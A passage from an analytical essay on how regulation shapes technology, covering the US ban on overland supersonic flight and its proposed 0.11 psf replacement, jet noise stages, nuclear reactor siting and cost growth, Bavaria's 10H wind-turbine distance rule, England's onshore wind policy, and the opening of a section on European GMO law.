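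A commenter had predicted this, arguing that a ban on booms would make it unrealistic to seek finance for small supersonic aircraft, because a company would have to pay for design and prototypes before learning whether it could legally operate the product. The agency accepted that the risk was real but thought industry should carry it. It also issued the rule years before any airliner was ready, so that nobody would invest on the assumption that overland booms would become legal. It hoped to encourage other designs, such as the supercritical wing, which lets an aircraft cruise efficiently just below the speed of sound. Makers of ordinary airliners did adopt such wings, although rising fuel prices alone gave them enough reason to do so.

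### Did the ban kill supersonic travel?

Dourado and Hammond argue that it did, at least for private developers. Their first reason is the size of the market. The United States has nearly seven domestic passenger flights for every international one, and Gulfstream has estimated that only a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft take place over water. In a survey, most business-jet operators put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero under the ban and at 50 per cent without it.

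Their second reason is that the ban blocked supersonic business jets, the first step on the learning curve. Small jets are cheaper to develop and make weaker booms, and profits from rich customers could have paid for larger aircraft. Governments meanwhile started with airliners for 100 to 300 passengers, which were much harder to build and to fill.

Seven market studies mostly predict sales of between 18 and 45 supersonic business jets a year. A 2001 committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, expected at least 20 a year and considered flight over land essential for this class of aircraft. Sales on that scale would greatly lower the price by spreading the development cost over more aircraft. Concorde cost about $27 billion to develop in 2016 dollars, or $1.35 billion for each of the 20 aircraft built. Spread over the 180 to 450 jets forecast for ten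 years, the same sum would come to $60 million to $150 million each, and a small jet should cost much less to develop.

These forecasts deserve some suspicion because five of the seven studies came from or through companies that hoped to build such a jet. One of these companies, Aerion, closed in 2021 after failing to raise the money for its design. The ban may have deterred investors, but a new supersonic engine and airframe would be expensive to develop under any rule.

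Congress, however, ended the American supersonic airliner project before the speed ban existed. President Kennedy had announced the project in June 1963, a day after Pan Am took options on six Concordes. The government wanted an aircraft that would carry up to 300 people at Mach 3, while Concorde carried at most 128 at Mach 2. Air friction at Mach 3 produces too much heat for aluminium, so the designers turned to titanium, but after years of work they still had no way to make the airframe. Kennedy had wanted manufacturers to pay at least 25 per cent of the cost, but none of the bidders offered more than 10 per cent. The planned weight reached 750,000 pounds, and the prototype was about twice as noisy as the specification allowed.

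The sonic boom still contributed to that decision. The Oklahoma City tests had turned the public against the aircraft, and the expectation that it would be too loud to fly over land had already shrunk its market. But the boom itself caused this, not the FAA's rule. Without the rule, Congress, the courts or the states might have found another way to keep a 2-pound boom away from cities. The realistic alternative to the ban in 1973 was probably a different restriction, though arguments about the ban tend to compare it with unrestricted flight.

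Concorde is a better test, because the ban left its main market open. It flew at full speed over the Atlantic for 27 years. Its estimated cost had risen from at most £95 million to £1,096 million by 1975, or about £4.26 billion with interest and exchange-rate changes. Airlines had placed more than 70 orders, and Dourado and Hammond attribute the wave of cancellations to the oil crisis of late 1973. But Pan Am and TWA had given up their options in January 1973, two months before the ban became final and almost three years after the FAA proposed it. Only 14 Concordes carried passengers. A return ticket across the Atlantic cost more than $15,000 in 2016 dollars, and Air France dropped its Washington and Mexico City services in 1982 because the aircraft were flying half empty.

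Concorde was also extremely loud at take-off, when it used afterburners, which inject fuel into the exhaust for extra thrust. The United States did not let it land until 1976, and New York's port authority kept it out of Kennedy airport for longer. Concorde lost money on an ocean route between rich cities, so it might not have made money over land either. Dourado and Hammond concede that the ban on overland supersonic flight "merely contributed" to its commercial failure.

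The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, flew from Moscow to Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, a route entirely over land where no ban applied. It made 55 scheduled passenger flights in seven months before a fatal crash on a test flight ended the service. The case provides little evidence about demand, because the aircraft was unreliable and the economy was planned. But it shows that legal access to an overland route was not enough to sustain a supersonic service with the technology of the time.

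The supersonic airliners of the 1970s most likely failed because of their fuel consumption, cost and poorly chosen sizes, with the sonic boom and the ban further reducing their chances. The ban probably mattered more from around 2000, when lighter materials and computer simulation had made a small, quieter jet conceivable and its likely buyers flew mostly over land. But the evidence for this later effect is forecasts about a jet that nobody has sold.

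### Loudness limits for ordinary jets

For ordinary jets, the FAA limits the noise itself. The maker of a new design measures its loudness beside the runway, under the takeoff path and under the landing approach. The limits depend on the aircraft's weight, and the agency tightens them in numbered stages. Stage 2 dates from 1969 and Stage 3 from the 1970s. According to the FAA's *Civil Supersonic Airplane Noise Type Certification Standards and Operating Rules* (2008), the agency adopted Stage 4 in July 2005 for designs submitted from January 2006. Stage 5 has applied to large new designs since 2018.

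To meet Stage 4, a design must be quieter than the three Stage 3 limits by a total of at least 10 decibels. Stage 5 raises the total to 17, an average of a little under 6 decibels at each measuring point. A cut of that size removes nearly three-quarters of the sound energy, but the aircraft sounds only about a third quieter.

The main engineering change was to the engine. Early jets sent all their air through the hot core and expelled it very fast. In a modern *turbofan*, a large fan pushes most of the air around the core at a lower speed. The *bypass ratio*, which is the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it, was zero in Concorde's engines.

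Some simplified physics explains why this made jets both quieter and cheaper to run. At the start of the take-off run, thrust *F* is roughly the mass of air expelled each second, *m*, times its speed *v*:

*F* = *m* × *v*

An engine that moves a mass *m* of air per second at exhaust speed *v* produces a thrust *F* = *mv* and gives the air energy at a rate of ½*mv*², or ½*Fv*. Halving the exhaust speed and doubling the mass of air therefore gives the same thrust for half the energy. The mathematician James Lighthill showed in 1952 that the sound power of a jet grows roughly as *A* × *v*<sup>8</sup>, where *A* is the area of the nozzle. Thrust grows as *A* × *v*², so for a given thrust the sound power grows as *v*<sup>6</sup>. Halving the exhaust speed cuts the sound power to one sixty-fourth, or by 18 decibels. The reduction is smaller in real engines because the fan and the airframe also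 make noise.

Airlines therefore had a reason to buy quieter engines even without any noise rule. The largest single step towards quieter jets was the engine with a high bypass ratio, which engineers first developed in the 1960s to give a military transport, the C-5 Galaxy, the range it needed. The Boeing 747 first flew with similar engines in February 1969, months before the first federal noise limits came into force.

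Later stages also followed the technology more than they led it. The FAA describes each tightening as based on advances in noise reduction, and the law requires its limits to be economically reasonable and technologically practicable. The stages alone therefore cannot show how much of the fall in noise the rules caused, because limits would also fall if a regulator waited for quieter engines and then required them.

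The rules probably made the most difference where quietness cost money. Sound-absorbing linings inside the engine casing add weight and save no fuel, so airlines would otherwise have had little reason to pay for them. Old aircraft are the clearest case. In 1990 Congress ordered the larger Stage 2 jets out of service by the end of 1999, and many airlines responded by fitting them with hush kits, a kind of muffler designed to bring them just within the Stage 3 limit. The kits usually increased fuel consumption, but they did make the aircraft somewhat quieter for neighbours. Fuel economy seems likely to explain most of the change in engine design, while the limits reduced noise somewhat further, sped up the retirement of old jets and stopped makers from later giving up quietness for some other gain.

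The same physics makes supersonic aircraft harder to quiet. An engine can only push an aircraft forward by expelling air faster than the aircraft is moving. An airliner flying at 575 miles per hour can therefore use a fairly slow exhaust, but at Mach 2 the exhaust has to exceed about 1,320 miles per hour. A large fan cannot expel air that fast efficiently, and it adds drag. Engineers can therefore reduce an ordinary jet's noise near the airport without giving up its speed, which is much harder to do for a supersonic jet.

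Regulators have disagreed over whether to allow for this difference. In 1978 the FAA exempted existing Concordes from its noise limits and required later supersonic aircraft to meet Stage 2. Dourado and Hammond would start supersonic designs at Stage 3 and tighten the limit once the industry had grown. A proposal in the Federal Register (2020) set limits stricter than Stage 4 but looser than Stage 5. The FAA then turned to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. ICAO has since developed a standard that holds new supersonic designs to the same limits as modern passenger jets, according to the FAA's web page *Supersonic Flight*, updated in July 2026. Equal limits favour slower supersonic aircraft, whose engines can use larger fans.

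### A limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot

On 6 June 2025 an executive order directed the FAA to repeal the speed ban and replace it with a noise-based standard. Under the resulting proposal, which the magazine Flying reported on 30 June 2026, an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over the United States if the overpressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's 1.94. Operators would have to demonstrate compliance to the FAA once, by measurement or modelling, and show that they could stay within the limit in routine flight.

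The proposal is a performance standard in form, since it does not prescribe a method, but in practice the number favours one method, *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air at cruising height. The shock wave therefore speeds up and bends as it descends, and if the aircraft is flying slowly enough, the wave turns back upwards before it reaches the ground. In still air, this works if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, which is about 770 miles per hour. Mach 1 at high altitude is about 660 miles per hour, so the upper limit is roughly 770 ÷ 660, or Mach 1.17. Only a faint rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise, reaches the ground.

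The FAA based the figure of 0.11 on NASA's measurements of Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 study of faint, indirect booms that reached New England from Concorde. It chose that level because only the rumble and unheard indirect booms fell below it. The agency expects the first operators to use Mach cutoff, which Boom Supersonic demonstrated on 10 February 2025.

The other approach is to change the shape of the aircraft. NASA's experimental X-59 is shaped to keep its shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. The FAA thinks this approach needs more research, and the proposal would forbid any such flight that produced more than 0.11 pounds.

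The exclusion results partly from setting the limit in peak overpressure. Listeners judge a boom by how suddenly the pressure rises as well as by its peak. Dourado and Hammond report experiments in which people could not hear a pressure wave when it rose gradually, even though its size and duration were unchanged. Shaped booms use this effect, but the limit ignores how fast the pressure rises. In 1973 the agency criticised manufacturers for offering no evidence that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. It has now adopted overpressure itself, saying it lacks the data to set a tolerable level on a better scale. Pressure at the ground is an imperfect proxy for the harm, though a closer one than speed was.

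A different noise limit would have favoured a different design. Dourado and Hammond proposed an initial daytime limit of 85–90 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower or motorcycle, and a night limit of 65–70, both on a scale weighted for human hearing. Wind-tunnel tests for NASA in 2012 had already produced model booms that listeners would perceive as 79 decibels, though on a somewhat different scale. The proposed daytime limit might therefore have allowed aircraft shaped to soften their booms. It would also have exposed many more people to audible booms, and it was justified by a comparison with noises that most of them can see coming or switch off.

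The choice affects how much time passengers could save. The table uses a route of 2,500 miles and ignores take-off and landing.

| Type of flight | Cruising speed (mph) | Hours | Allowed over land by the proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliner | 575 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Mach cutoff, Mach 1.17 | 770 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Shaped boom, Mach 1.5 | 990 | 2.5 | Only if the boom stays within 0.11 |
| Concorde, Mach 2 | 1,320 | 1.9 | No |

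Mach cutoff saves about an hour, less than half of what Concorde's speed would have saved. The highest permissible speed depends on the weather, so the operator must know the winds and temperatures along the route, calculate that speed and stay below it. An aircraft that accelerates through Mach 1 or turns sharply can also briefly focus its shock waves on a small area. The FAA chose not to regulate these "focus booms" because they are short and pilots can reduce them by flying gently.

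### The timetable

The X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025, for 67 minutes at up to 230 miles per hour (AIN, 2026, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*). It reached its target speed and altitude on 12 June 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*) and had flown at Mach 1.53 by October (NASA, 2026). NASA took the aircraft over from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November, after 41 flights (Ryan, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*). NASA plans to run acoustic tests over California next, then fly over several American communities and survey the residents. The surveys would supply the evidence on acceptable booms that was missing in 1973.

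The rules may arrive before that evidence. In July 2026 the FAA aimed to finish two of them by mid-2027. The first is the 0.11-pound limit. The second would set permanent limits for take-off, landing and supersonic cruise. The executive order requires the second rule to reflect what communities find acceptable. ICAO does not expect to complete its own standard for the boom in cruise before 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait that long.

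The first rule alone will not put passengers on supersonic aircraft, because the FAA also needs take-off and landing limits before it can certify a new design. The agency expects no applications for certification under that rule alone, and it forecasts no operators in the first two years and five in the third. Two companies are developing supersonic passenger aircraft for use in the United States. If they design for Mach cutoff because it is the only method they can count on, they will gain experience with it while surveys on the shaped boom are still pending. The industry may already be committed to the slower aircraft if a looser limit comes later.

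## Siting: nuclear plants and wind turbines

A siting rule limits where a machine may stand but leaves the machine legal. Like the ban on supersonic flight over land, it can still remove most of a technology's market. American regulators kept nuclear reactors out of cities in the 1960s, and utilities kept ordering them in record numbers. But when Bavaria required wind turbines to stand farther from homes in 2014, developers almost stopped applying to build them. The two rules differed in how much usable land they left and in whether anyone would pay for the alternative.

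### Distance measured as a radiation dose

The main danger of a nuclear plant is an accident that releases radioactive material. Distance lets the material disperse and gives people time to leave, so the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, put its first reactors far from towns. As later sites moved closer, designers began to enclose reactors in sealed steel or concrete structures called *containments*. Nearly every American plant built after 1957 had one, according to Walker's history of nuclear regulation, *Containing the Atom* (1992).

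In 1959 the AEC's regulatory staff drafted siting rules that relied mainly on distance. Industry objected, and so did the AEC's own expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The 1962 criteria let developers substitute *engineered safeguards*, meaning equipment that prevents or contains a release, for some of the distance.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* still contains the method. The applicant assumes that a certain amount of radioactive material escapes from the reactor core, then uses the containment's expected leak rate and the local weather to calculate three distances:

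- The *exclusion area* is land that the operator controls and where people do not normally live. Someone standing at its edge for the first two hours must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem is about forty times what a typical American now receives in a year.)
- The *low population zone* has few enough residents for the authorities to protect or evacuate them. The same dose limits apply at its outer edge, but for the whole time the cloud takes to pass.
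- The *population centre distance* is the distance to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone.

A simplified calculation shows how equipment could replace distance. Suppose that the dose *D* at distance *r* is proportional to the leak rate *L* and falls with the 1.5 power of distance:

*D* = *k* × *L* / *r*<sup>1.5</sup>

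The distance at which the dose just meets the limit is then proportional to *L*<sup>2/3</sup>. A containment that leaks a tenth as much needs 22 per cent of the distance, so a 16-mile zone shrinks to about 3.5 miles. The rule worked like a performance standard, because it limited the dose and let the developer choose between buying land and building a tighter plant.

### A reactor in New York City

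The Consolidated Edison Company (Con Edison) tested this trade-off almost immediately. In December 1962 it applied to build a 1,000-megawatt reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. The largest American nuclear plant then running produced 275 megawatts, and 112 of those came from burning oil. Con Edison wanted the reactor in the city mainly to reduce transmission costs, since it had to bury many of its urban power lines at about $3 million a mile.

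The AEC's sample calculation gave a reactor of this size an exclusion distance of one mile, a low population zone reaching more than 16 miles and a distance of more than 21 miles to the nearest population centre. Ravenswood's exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people lived or worked within five miles of it. Con Edison had to compensate for the whole shortfall with engineering, so it proposed a concrete dome seven feet thick with two steel linings, and pumps that would return any leakage between the linings to the interior.

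The AEC's staff calculated that doses would exceed the 1962 limits even if every safeguard worked as planned, and thought it nearly impossible to prove that essentially nothing would escape. Residents organised against the plant, and David Lilienthal, a former AEC chairman, told Congress that he "would not dream" of living in Queens if it had a large reactor. Con Edison withdrew in January 1964, saying that it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. A member of the advisory committee remarked that this did not fit the company's earlier emphasis on avoiding long transmission lines.

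Con Edison's chairman, Harland Forbes, had argued that a reactor was either safe or not, whether it would affect 500 people or five million. The staff replied that authorities could evacuate thousands of people but not millions, and that a small release that would disperse harmlessly over farmland could be serious in a city. They also wanted to see the new safeguards work at remote sites before relying on them in crowded ones.

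Other utilities met the same resistance. Boston Edison wanted to build a reactor nine miles from the centre of Boston, with a million people living within ten miles of the site. In January 1966 the AEC's head of reactor licensing told the company, which then moved the project to Plymouth, that the staff would not approve the site until the safeguards had a longer record. Public Service Electric and Gas (PSEG), a New Jersey utility, gave up a site 17 miles from Philadelphia for one in a sparsely populated township.

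The AEC never published the limit it was applying. Its staff had asked for an open ban on city reactors, partly to spare utilities the cost of hopeless applications. The commissioners refused because they thought a ban would discourage the industry. The staff instead privately adopted Indian Point as a benchmark and opposed any large reactor with more people living around it. Indian Point was 24 miles from New York City, and Con Edison was adding a second unit there. Zion, between Chicago and Milwaukee, later became another benchmark.

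These limits redirected nuclear power without slowing it much. Utilities moved their plants tens of miles and added equipment. The plans for Indian Point's second reactor included two independent emergency cooling systems and a water-cooled steel tank to catch a melted core, although the finished plant did not have the tank. At Zion, the staff required charcoal filters for radioactive iodine because of the population nearby. Siting was only part of the reason for this equipment. Walker shows that the advisory committee also worried that an accident in a large reactor could breach the containment. Moving was affordable. Even if Con Edison had buried a new line all the way from Indian Point, 24 miles at $3 million a mile would have cost $72 million, and rural lines can run overhead for much less.

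### Reactors at sea

By 1971 utilities in the Northeast and on the West Coast were struggling to find any acceptable site for nuclear plants. Public opposition, earthquake risk and environmental concerns had almost stopped the search, according to *Floating Nuclear Power Plants*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In July 1971 a federal court also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose regulatory work the NRC took over in 1975, to write thorough environmental impact statements for nuclear projects.

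Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, and the conglomerate Tenneco responded by planning to put reactors on the ocean. Their joint venture, Offshore Power Systems, would mass-produce 1,200-megawatt plants on concrete barges at a factory in Jacksonville, Florida, and tow them to moorings behind breakwaters. Westinghouse's president predicted that factory production could halve the usual construction time. The utility PSEG became the first customer, and a spokesman for it called floating reactors "the only answer" to the siting problem. According to What is Nuclear's *Offshore nuclear power plants*, the site PSEG chose was 2.8 miles off the New Jersey coast.

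Siting plants at sea raised other problems. Regulators had to consider ship collisions, fishing grounds and what would happen if a melting core burned through the barge into the ocean. Nearby counties voted two to one against the plant in non-binding referendums, and the New Jersey legislature refused to introduce a bill transferring the site to PSEG. The GAO's *Before Licensing Floating Nuclear Power Plants, Many Answers Are Needed* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the applicants had spent about $300 million and that the first licence was more than three years late.

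However, the project lost its market before it could get its licence. The oil crisis of 1973 raised the cost of borrowing and slowed the growth of electricity demand. PSEG postponed delivery of the first plant from 1981 to 1985 and then to 1988, Tenneco left in 1975, and the Ford administration declined to buy four plants to rescue the venture. *Waves of Uncertainty* (Wellock, 2013) recounts that PSEG gave slack demand as "the only reason" when it cancelled all four of its orders in late 1978. The dates support this explanation, though a company might prefer it to admitting defeat by its neighbours. PSEG had postponed its own plant by seven years, while the licence was about three years late.

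A senior Department of Energy official instead blamed environmental laws and indecisive regulators. He reported this to the White House in March 1979, two and a half weeks before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident delayed the licence further.

The NRC's *Manufacturing License No. ML-1*, issued on 17 December 1982, finally allowed Offshore Power Systems to build up to eight plants at Jacksonville. Each plant had to include a "core ladle" to hold a melted core, and no reactor could leave the factory until the NRC approved its final design. By then there were no buyers, and Westinghouse closed the business in 1984.

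Offshore Power Systems was created because land sites were scarce, and falling demand best explains its failure. The siting problem redirected engineering effort for about a decade, but a new design that needs a factory also needs a series of orders. Russia has since shown that a floating reactor can work at a much smaller scale, with a 70-megawatt plant that has served the Arctic port of Pevek since 2020. The NRC's *Maritime Nuclear Applications* states that the agency is ready to license floating plants under its existing rules and will draw on its experience with Offshore Power Systems.

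### California's waste condition

In California, earthquakes had already narrowed the choice of sites. Doubts about nearby faults ended plans for two coastal plants in the 1960s, including one at Bodega Bay beside the San Andreas fault. In 1976 the state barred approval of new nuclear plants at any site until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste, the most radioactive kind.

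Utilities challenged the law because the Atomic Energy Act reserves the regulation of radiation safety to the federal government. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the condition. States had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether its costs were reasonable, and California argued that plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for them. The justices accepted this economic purpose and declined to look for a hidden motive. A state would have lost if it had justified the same moratorium by the danger of radiation.

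The law did not apply to the four large reactors then under construction at San Onofre and Diablo Canyon, which started up in the 1980s. California has built none since. In 1978, San Diego Gas & Electric abandoned its planned Sundesert plant after the legislature declined to exempt it. San Onofre closed for good in 2013, and a 2022 state law allowed Diablo Canyon to run until 2030. As of 2026, the United States has no permanent repository for high-level waste, so the law's condition remains unmet after fifty years.

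California's law probably stopped Sundesert, or at least finished it off, but for the next two or three decades it mostly forbade reactors that nobody was trying to build. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered in the later 1970s, including those in states without such a law, and ordered no more until the 2000s. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia have repealed similar restrictions since 2016, and none of them has gained a reactor so far.

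The law also gave Californian utilities no way to comply through research, because they could not open a federal waste repository themselves. A firm that faces a dose limit, by contrast, can pay for tighter containment. No amount of spending by a utility would have reduced the cost of removing the restricted attribute.

### Did safety rules raise costs tenfold?

AI Impacts states that safety oversight has raised the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States tenfold. The claim covers both the size of the increase and its cause. If both are right, rules about safety and location did far more than change where reactors were built.

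The size is roughly right if one compares the extremes. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected construction costs, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. Some American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost about $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity. Those still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened cost about $1,800 to $11,000. The increase was therefore about tenfold for the most expensive plants and much smaller for many others.

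The cause is harder to establish. Regulators did add requirements, sometimes to half-built plants, which meant tearing out finished work. Delay also raised costs. If a utility spends money evenly over the construction period and pays 12 per cent interest, stretching the work from five years to ten raises the final bill by about 41 per cent, even if the plant needs no more concrete or steel.

Other things changed besides regulation. Utilities ordered much larger reactors before they had experience with smaller ones. Con Edison, for example, jumped from 275 to 1,000 megawatts. Many utilities commissioned their own variants of a design, so builders had less chance to learn by repetition. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of American plants item by item and found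 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

Soft costs depend partly on regulation, because stricter inspection requires more supervisors and paperwork, so these figures cannot show the exact share due to the rules. Lovering and colleagues found much milder cost increases in France than in the United States, and falling costs in South Korea, where builders repeated similar designs. Safe reactors can evidently cost much less than American ones did. But France and South Korea also had different regulators, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of lighter oversight from those of better construction.

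Regulation alone raised costs by less than a factor of ten. If costs did rise tenfold, from 1 to 10, and regulation caused a third of the rise, removing it would lower the cost only to 7. AI Impacts describes a slower mechanism, in which fewer plants meant less learning. This is easier to defend, although weak demand also reduced the number of plants.

### Bavaria's ten-times-height rule

Wind turbines cannot melt down, and their externality is mainly what neighbours see and hear. In November 2014 Bavaria, Germany's largest state by area, required every new turbine to stand at least ten times its own height from the nearest settlement. This "10H" rule was meant to make wind power more acceptable to the public.

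Stede and May (2020), in *Way Off*, assembled monthly data on construction permits in every German district for turbines built between 2010 and 2018. They used difference-in-differences, as Dugoua did for the ozone treaty, to compare Bavaria with the other German states. Those states made a good comparison group because they had the same national subsidies and, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Most German states have no interest in wind power minimum-distance rules* (2018), none of them had used the federal law that let states set their own distances. Bavaria's rule cut permits there by up to 90 per cent. In an update, Stede, Blauert and May (2021), in *Way Off*, found that new capacity fell by 62 to 90 per cent.

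The fall in permits was about as large as the loss of available land. A little geometry shows why a seemingly moderate distance can remove so much of it. The average required distance was 1,900 metres, which corresponds to a turbine 190 metres tall. Imagine villages on a square grid three kilometres apart, and treat each village as a point. As long as the circles around the villages do not overlap, the share of land left for turbines is

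1 − π*r*² / *s*²

where *r* is the required distance and *s* is the spacing between villages. For larger distances the formula needs a correction for the overlap, which the last row of the table includes.

| Rule in this example | Required distance | Land left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 1,000 m | 65% |
| 10H, turbine 150 m tall | 1,500 m | 21% |
| 10H, turbine 190 m tall | 1,900 m | 2% |

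Increasing the distance by less than a factor of two removes nearly all the available land. In the same example, cutting turbine height from 190 to 150 metres opens about nine times as much land, which gives developers a reason to design to the threshold. They did build shorter turbines, and Stede and colleagues estimate that the lower energy yield raised the cost of electricity by about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Reaching the same total output would eventually take more turbines, which defeats the purpose of a rule meant to make them more acceptable.

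Several other sources support the econometric result. BWE Bayern, the state branch of the wind industry's association, counted about 400 applications in 2013, fewer than 50 a year from 2015 and almost none from 2017. The association has an interest in blaming the rule, and some of the 400 may have come from developers hurrying to apply before an expected restriction. But the state government's own evaluation reached a similar conclusion. It found that wind power had stalled throughout Germany but that the slump came earlier and went deeper in Bavaria, as Clean Energy Wire's *Bavaria's turbine distance rules delayed wind power expansion* reported in 2022. Bavaria added eight turbines in each of 2020 and 2021, and it received no new applications in 2021.

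The estimates may exaggerate the loss to Germany if developers moved their investment from Bavaria to other states. National permits did hold steady at first after 2014. But the abandoned Bavarian projects cannot all have moved, because wind farms depend on leases for local land, which developers cannot transfer to another state.

The rule also affected existing turbines, which owners often replace with fewer, larger ones (*repowering*). A taller replacement needs a greater distance under 10H, so it may be illegal on a site where the old turbine is legal. *Getting more with less?* (2022), a study of repowering, found that Bavaria had the largest share of existing turbines in areas that are now off limits.

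Municipalities could allow turbines closer than 10H through local planning, a route the state energy ministry publicised in 2017, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Bavaria allows deviations from distance regulation for new wind turbines* (2017). Applications still stayed near zero. Residents blamed councils that used this power, and those councils often received little of the income. In *Strikte Mindestabstände bremsen den Ausbau der Windenergie* (2019), Stede and May argued that fixed distances do little for acceptance and that giving municipalities a financial share would do more. The federal government also saw no sign that minimum distances made people more willing to accept turbines, so distance was a poor measure of what residents disliked.

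On 27 October 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Bavarian parliament relaxed the rule. From 16 November, the required distance fell to 1,000 metres in forests, near business areas, along motorways and railways, and in zones set aside for wind power (Bavarian government, 2022). A new federal law requiring each state to designate land for wind power added pressure. The Bavarian government's *Bayerischer Landtag beschließt Lockerung von 10H* (2022) reports that the state's economy minister predicted more than 1,000 new turbines in the coming years. Bavaria added only a handful in 2023, because wind farms take years to plan and few projects were in planning after eight years with so few applications.

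### England's onshore rule and the growth of offshore wind

On 18 June 2015 the British government told English councils to approve wind turbines only in areas that a local or neighbourhood plan had marked as suitable, and only if the developer had fully addressed local residents' concerns. Few plans marked any, and a council could read the second condition as giving a few objectors a veto. Applications for onshore wind in England fell by more than 90 per cent. The government loosened the wording slightly in 2023, and a Labour government removed both conditions on 8 July 2024, four days after the election.

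On the day in June 2015 when it introduced the planning rule, the government also announced that it would close its main subsidy scheme to new onshore wind farms a year early. It then kept onshore wind out of its subsidy auctions until the round that opened in 2021. Comparing England with Scotland helps to separate the effects of the planning rule and the subsidy cuts. Scottish developers lost the same subsidies, but Scotland sets its own planning policy, and they continued to win approval for large wind farms. The English planning rule therefore explains much of the difference between the two countries, but probably not all of it. Scotland is windier and less crowded, so more of its projects could survive without subsidy.

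Meanwhile British offshore wind capacity grew from about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2015 to about 15 in 2023. The timing suggests that the planning rule did not cause this growth by pushing turbines from land to sea. By 2010 offshore wind farms were already earning twice as much subsidy per unit of electricity as onshore ones, and Britain had more offshore capacity than any other country several years before the rule.

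The prices that developers accepted are better evidence of the cause. From 2014 the government offered *contracts for difference*, which guarantee a fixed price for each megawatt-hour. In the auction of early 2015, offshore projects won contracts at about £114–120 and onshore projects at around £80 (all in 2012 prices). The lowest offshore price fell to £57.50 by 2017 and about £40 in 2019. Larger turbines, cheaper finance and growing experience all helped lower prices, and the guaranteed contracts paid for the experience. In 2023 the government set its maximum price too low for developers facing higher costs, and it received no offshore bids. England's onshore rule was still in force that year, so restricting onshore wind was not enough to make developers build offshore.

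The same government restricted onshore turbines and supported offshore ones, and voters who disliked turbines near their homes may have made the offshore subsidies easier to defend. But someone still had to pay about £35–40 more per megawatt-hour for offshore power than for onshore power in 2015.

### When a siting rule moves a technology and when it starves it

Lehmann and Tafarte (2023) divide the cost of an exclusion zone into two parts. The *substitution effect* comes from moving production to sites where it costs more or less, and the *output effect* comes from needing more sites to supply the same amount. Bavaria's rule produced both, because it closed good sites and made turbines on the rest smaller. Developers can absorb these costs only while enough sites remain and the extra cost is less than their profit.

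American utilities in the 1960s could absorb large cost increases because they were regulated monopolies that could usually pass approved costs on to their customers, and because electricity demand was growing quickly. A wind developer selling at a price fixed by a national auction can't pass on added costs. If moving a turbine adds more to its costs than its expected profit, it builds nothing. The same siting rule can therefore redirect a technology in one market and halt it in another, and a change in demand can turn redirection into a halt, as happened to Offshore Power Systems.

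A subsidy for the alternative can make up for a small profit margin, which is how offshore wind grew. The subsidy also has to last long enough for costs to fall. The four floating reactors that PSEG ordered would have started this process, but the federal government would not buy the next four, and no other customer did.

The form of the rule affects what developers try to improve. Under the 1962 criteria, a utility that built a tighter containment could justify a closer site, until it reached the staff's unpublished limit on population. Under 10H, a Bavarian developer could put a turbine a hundred metres closer to a village by making it ten metres shorter, but could not put it any closer by halving its noise.

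## Genetic modification: crops in Europe and the United States

European law on genetically modified crops restricts the method a breeder used to change the plant, which is harder to check than an aircraft's noise or a turbine's distance from a village. Breeders used exempt methods where these could produce the same trait. Where no exempt method could, the crops almost disappeared from European fields, although European farm animals still eat them. American rules were triggered by other features, which developers learned to leave out.

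Two traits account for nearly all modified crops. *Herbicide tolerance* lets a farmer spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. *Insect resistance* usually comes from a gene of the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and the gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain pests. Most of these crops are *transgenic*, meaning they carry a gene from a species they could not breed with.

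### Where the two systems draw the line

A 1990 EU directive and its 2001 replacement require developers to get permission before planting or selling a genetically modified organism (GMO), one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Developers must submit a risk assessment, and sellers must label and trace the product. The law exempts *mutation breeding*, in which breeders expose seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals and keep any plants with a useful change. Legislators cited the method's long safety record.

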